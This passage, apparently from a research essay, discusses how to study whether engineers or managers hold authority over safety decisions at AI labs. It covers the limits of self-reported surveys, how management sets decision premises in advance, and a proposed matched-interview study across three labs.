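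A lab could run a rehearsal to see who objects to an unsafe release, since nobody should stage a real one for that purpose. The organisers would put a worrying result into a mock safety assessment, a manager would ask for approval by six o'clock, and observers would record who withheld it. People behave better when they know they are in an exercise, so the rehearsal would probably overstate how often engineers withhold approval. Asking engineers about a real disagreement within a few days would help to correct for this.

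Conduct is also an imperfect measure of what engineers believe. An engineer who gives way to her manager may still think the decision was hers but have chosen not to contest it that day. Another may refuse to sign because he is tired of his manager, rather than because he thinks the decision is his. Researchers need to record both what engineers claim and what they do, and ask why when the two differ.

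### Self-reports that miss real effects

People are often wrong about their own work, even when they have no reason to lie. In a 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gains in value were only 1.4 to 2 times.

Even those lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study that also measured how long tasks took, people overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points on average. Seven respondents to the 2026 survey reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, but they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the earlier finding.

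Anthropic's staff have given still higher numbers, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). When Anthropic checked early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

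A survey about authority asks engineers who should make a decision and who does make it. An engineer is the best source on who she thinks should decide, but she may be wrong about who does. Any such error also distorts the claim gap, which is the difference between the two answers. If engineers underestimate their own say by one point on a five-point scale, the gap grows by a point even though their view of who should decide hasn't changed.

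METR advises companies that want to measure productivity to define the question more carefully and to ask managers or productivity specialists instead of individual staff. Defining the question more carefully also applies to studying safety decisions, but asking managers applies only to establishing what happened. A manager can help establish who shortened a test but can't report what the engineer thought about it.

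### Decisions that management has already shaped

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, offered an explanation for why employees so often decide what their managers would have wanted. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he described a decision as a conclusion that a person draws from premises, some about facts and some about values. An organisation can supply some of the premises, such as a goal, a budget or a deadline, and let employees draw the conclusion, so it doesn't have to give an order for every choice.

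An engineer with three weeks until launch may choose a two-week test and truthfully report that she chose it. If asked who should decide how long testing lasts, she might answer "engineers" and think that they already do. But whoever set the launch date had made most of the decision before she started. Other conditions set in advance limit engineers' choices in the same way.

| What management has already fixed | What the engineer still decides |
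|---|---|
| The launch date | Which tests fit into the time left |
| The list of dangers to look for | How to test for each of them |
| The pass mark | Whether a borderline result counts as a pass |
| The computing budget | How many times to attempt each test |

In its questionnaire, Anthropic labelled a table as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which gave respondents a factual premise directly relevant to the question they were answering.

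A researcher can uncover some premises by asking, for each decision an engineer claims, what was already fixed, who fixed it, and whether the engineer should be able to reopen it. An engineer who claims the decision on how long a test runs but would never question the launch date is claiming much less than one who would. The hardest premises to find are those that nobody remembers setting. Asking the same people before and after a change of rules might expose a few, and OpenAI's replacement for its Preparedness Framework would be a good opportunity. If claims shifted within weeks of the new rules, the old rules had probably shaped the earlier claims. But the engineers' own arguments might have led to the new rules, so the researcher would have to find out who had asked for them.

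### Work that agents have taken over

Survey questions about technical work go out of date when AI agents do the work. The Decoder reports that Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025. The company's leadership has since put the share above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code, and one employee had written no code for about five months. But Anthropic wrote in its July document on Claude Opus 5 that AI was mainly speeding up the execution of engineering work, and research judgement much less.

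Some questions about the ten sample decisions will therefore go out of date sooner than others. A question about who writes the code for a safety test, which is part of decision 1, may already be about work that few engineers do, while one about who judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should last longer. Even so, METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant. People can stop doing a task long before they stop making the decision attached to it. They can also lose the decision without noticing, because they still have the task of approving it.

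The question of who chose the tests (decision 1) can have more than one correct answer. If an agent proposes 200 tests, an engineer skims the list and approves it, and a manager never sees it, then "engineers" and "an AI agent" are both correct. It would be better to ask who proposed the tests, who could have changed the list, and who has to answer for it if the tests miss a danger. Those questions would still make sense if agents did all the technical work. Some engineers may want to take a decision back from an agent and have no complaint about management, which is another reason to offer "someone else" as an answer.

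Changing the questions every few months would make it impossible to follow a trend. A sensible compromise is to keep a few questions word for word, replace the rest as the work changes, and ask the same people each time, as METR hopes to do with its survey.

### A study that could be run

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey or interview lab employees, managers and leaders about productivity. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 makes this look practical. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team examined internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. A study of who should make safety decisions could use similar methods.

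1. *Agree the terms.* The outside team and three labs settle in writing what the labs may redact. The labs get no veto over publication, and the team may disclose whether its findings depend on anything redacted.
2. *Ask everyone about scenarios.* All technical staff receive a one-time code and read four short scenarios of the kind set out earlier, about danger thresholds, safeguards, test length and pausing a single run. The deadline and the expertise of the manager vary at random. This comes first, so that talk of real disputes doesn't colour the answers.
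3. *Find real disagreements.* The team picks 20 recent safety assessments at random from each lab and reads the drafts, comments and messages around them. It looks for cases where an engineer recommended one thing and a manager chose another. Starting from assessments instead of complaints brings in the disagreements that ended quietly.
4. *Question both sides.* For each case, the engineer and the manager separately answer the same questions: who made the decision, who should have made it, and what somebody had already fixed. Neither sees the other's answers.
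5. *Follow up fairly.* The team interviews a random fifth of the people from step 4, whatever they answered, and reports every change of mind.

Matched answers can separate situations that look identical in a one-sided survey. In each row below, a manager has overruled an engineer.

| The engineer thinks the decision belonged to | The manager thinks it belonged to | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
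| Engineers | Management | They disagree about authority as well as about the safety question |
| Management | Management | They disagree only about the safety question |
| Engineers | Engineers | The manager accepts the engineer's claim but went against it, perhaps under pressure from above |
| Management | Engineers | The engineer had more authority than she realised, and the manager took her recommendation as mere advice |

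Comparing the answers from step 4 with those from the anonymous scenarios also helps check both. The engineers in step 4 can't be anonymous to the team, because their names are in the records. If they claim far fewer decisions as their own than engineers do in the scenarios, fear may be one reason. If the two sets of answers agree, the scenarios are probably a fair guide to real cases.

Redaction could still spoil the results. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He said the details could help others go faster. A count of how many engineers claim a decision wouldn't help anyone build a better model, so a lab would have less excuse to hide it. Redacting the records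 of individual disagreements would be easier to justify, since many would contain test results and details of safeguards.

With 20 assessments from each lab, the study might find about 60 disagreements, enough to tell a common pattern from a rare one but not to compare the labs with any confidence. It would miss arguments that people had only in person, engineers who resigned before the survey, and cases in which an engineer saw what the manager wanted and never made a recommendation. Management's influence may be strongest in those last cases. The labs would also have to agree to take part, and those that did would probably be the ones whose managers expected favourable results.
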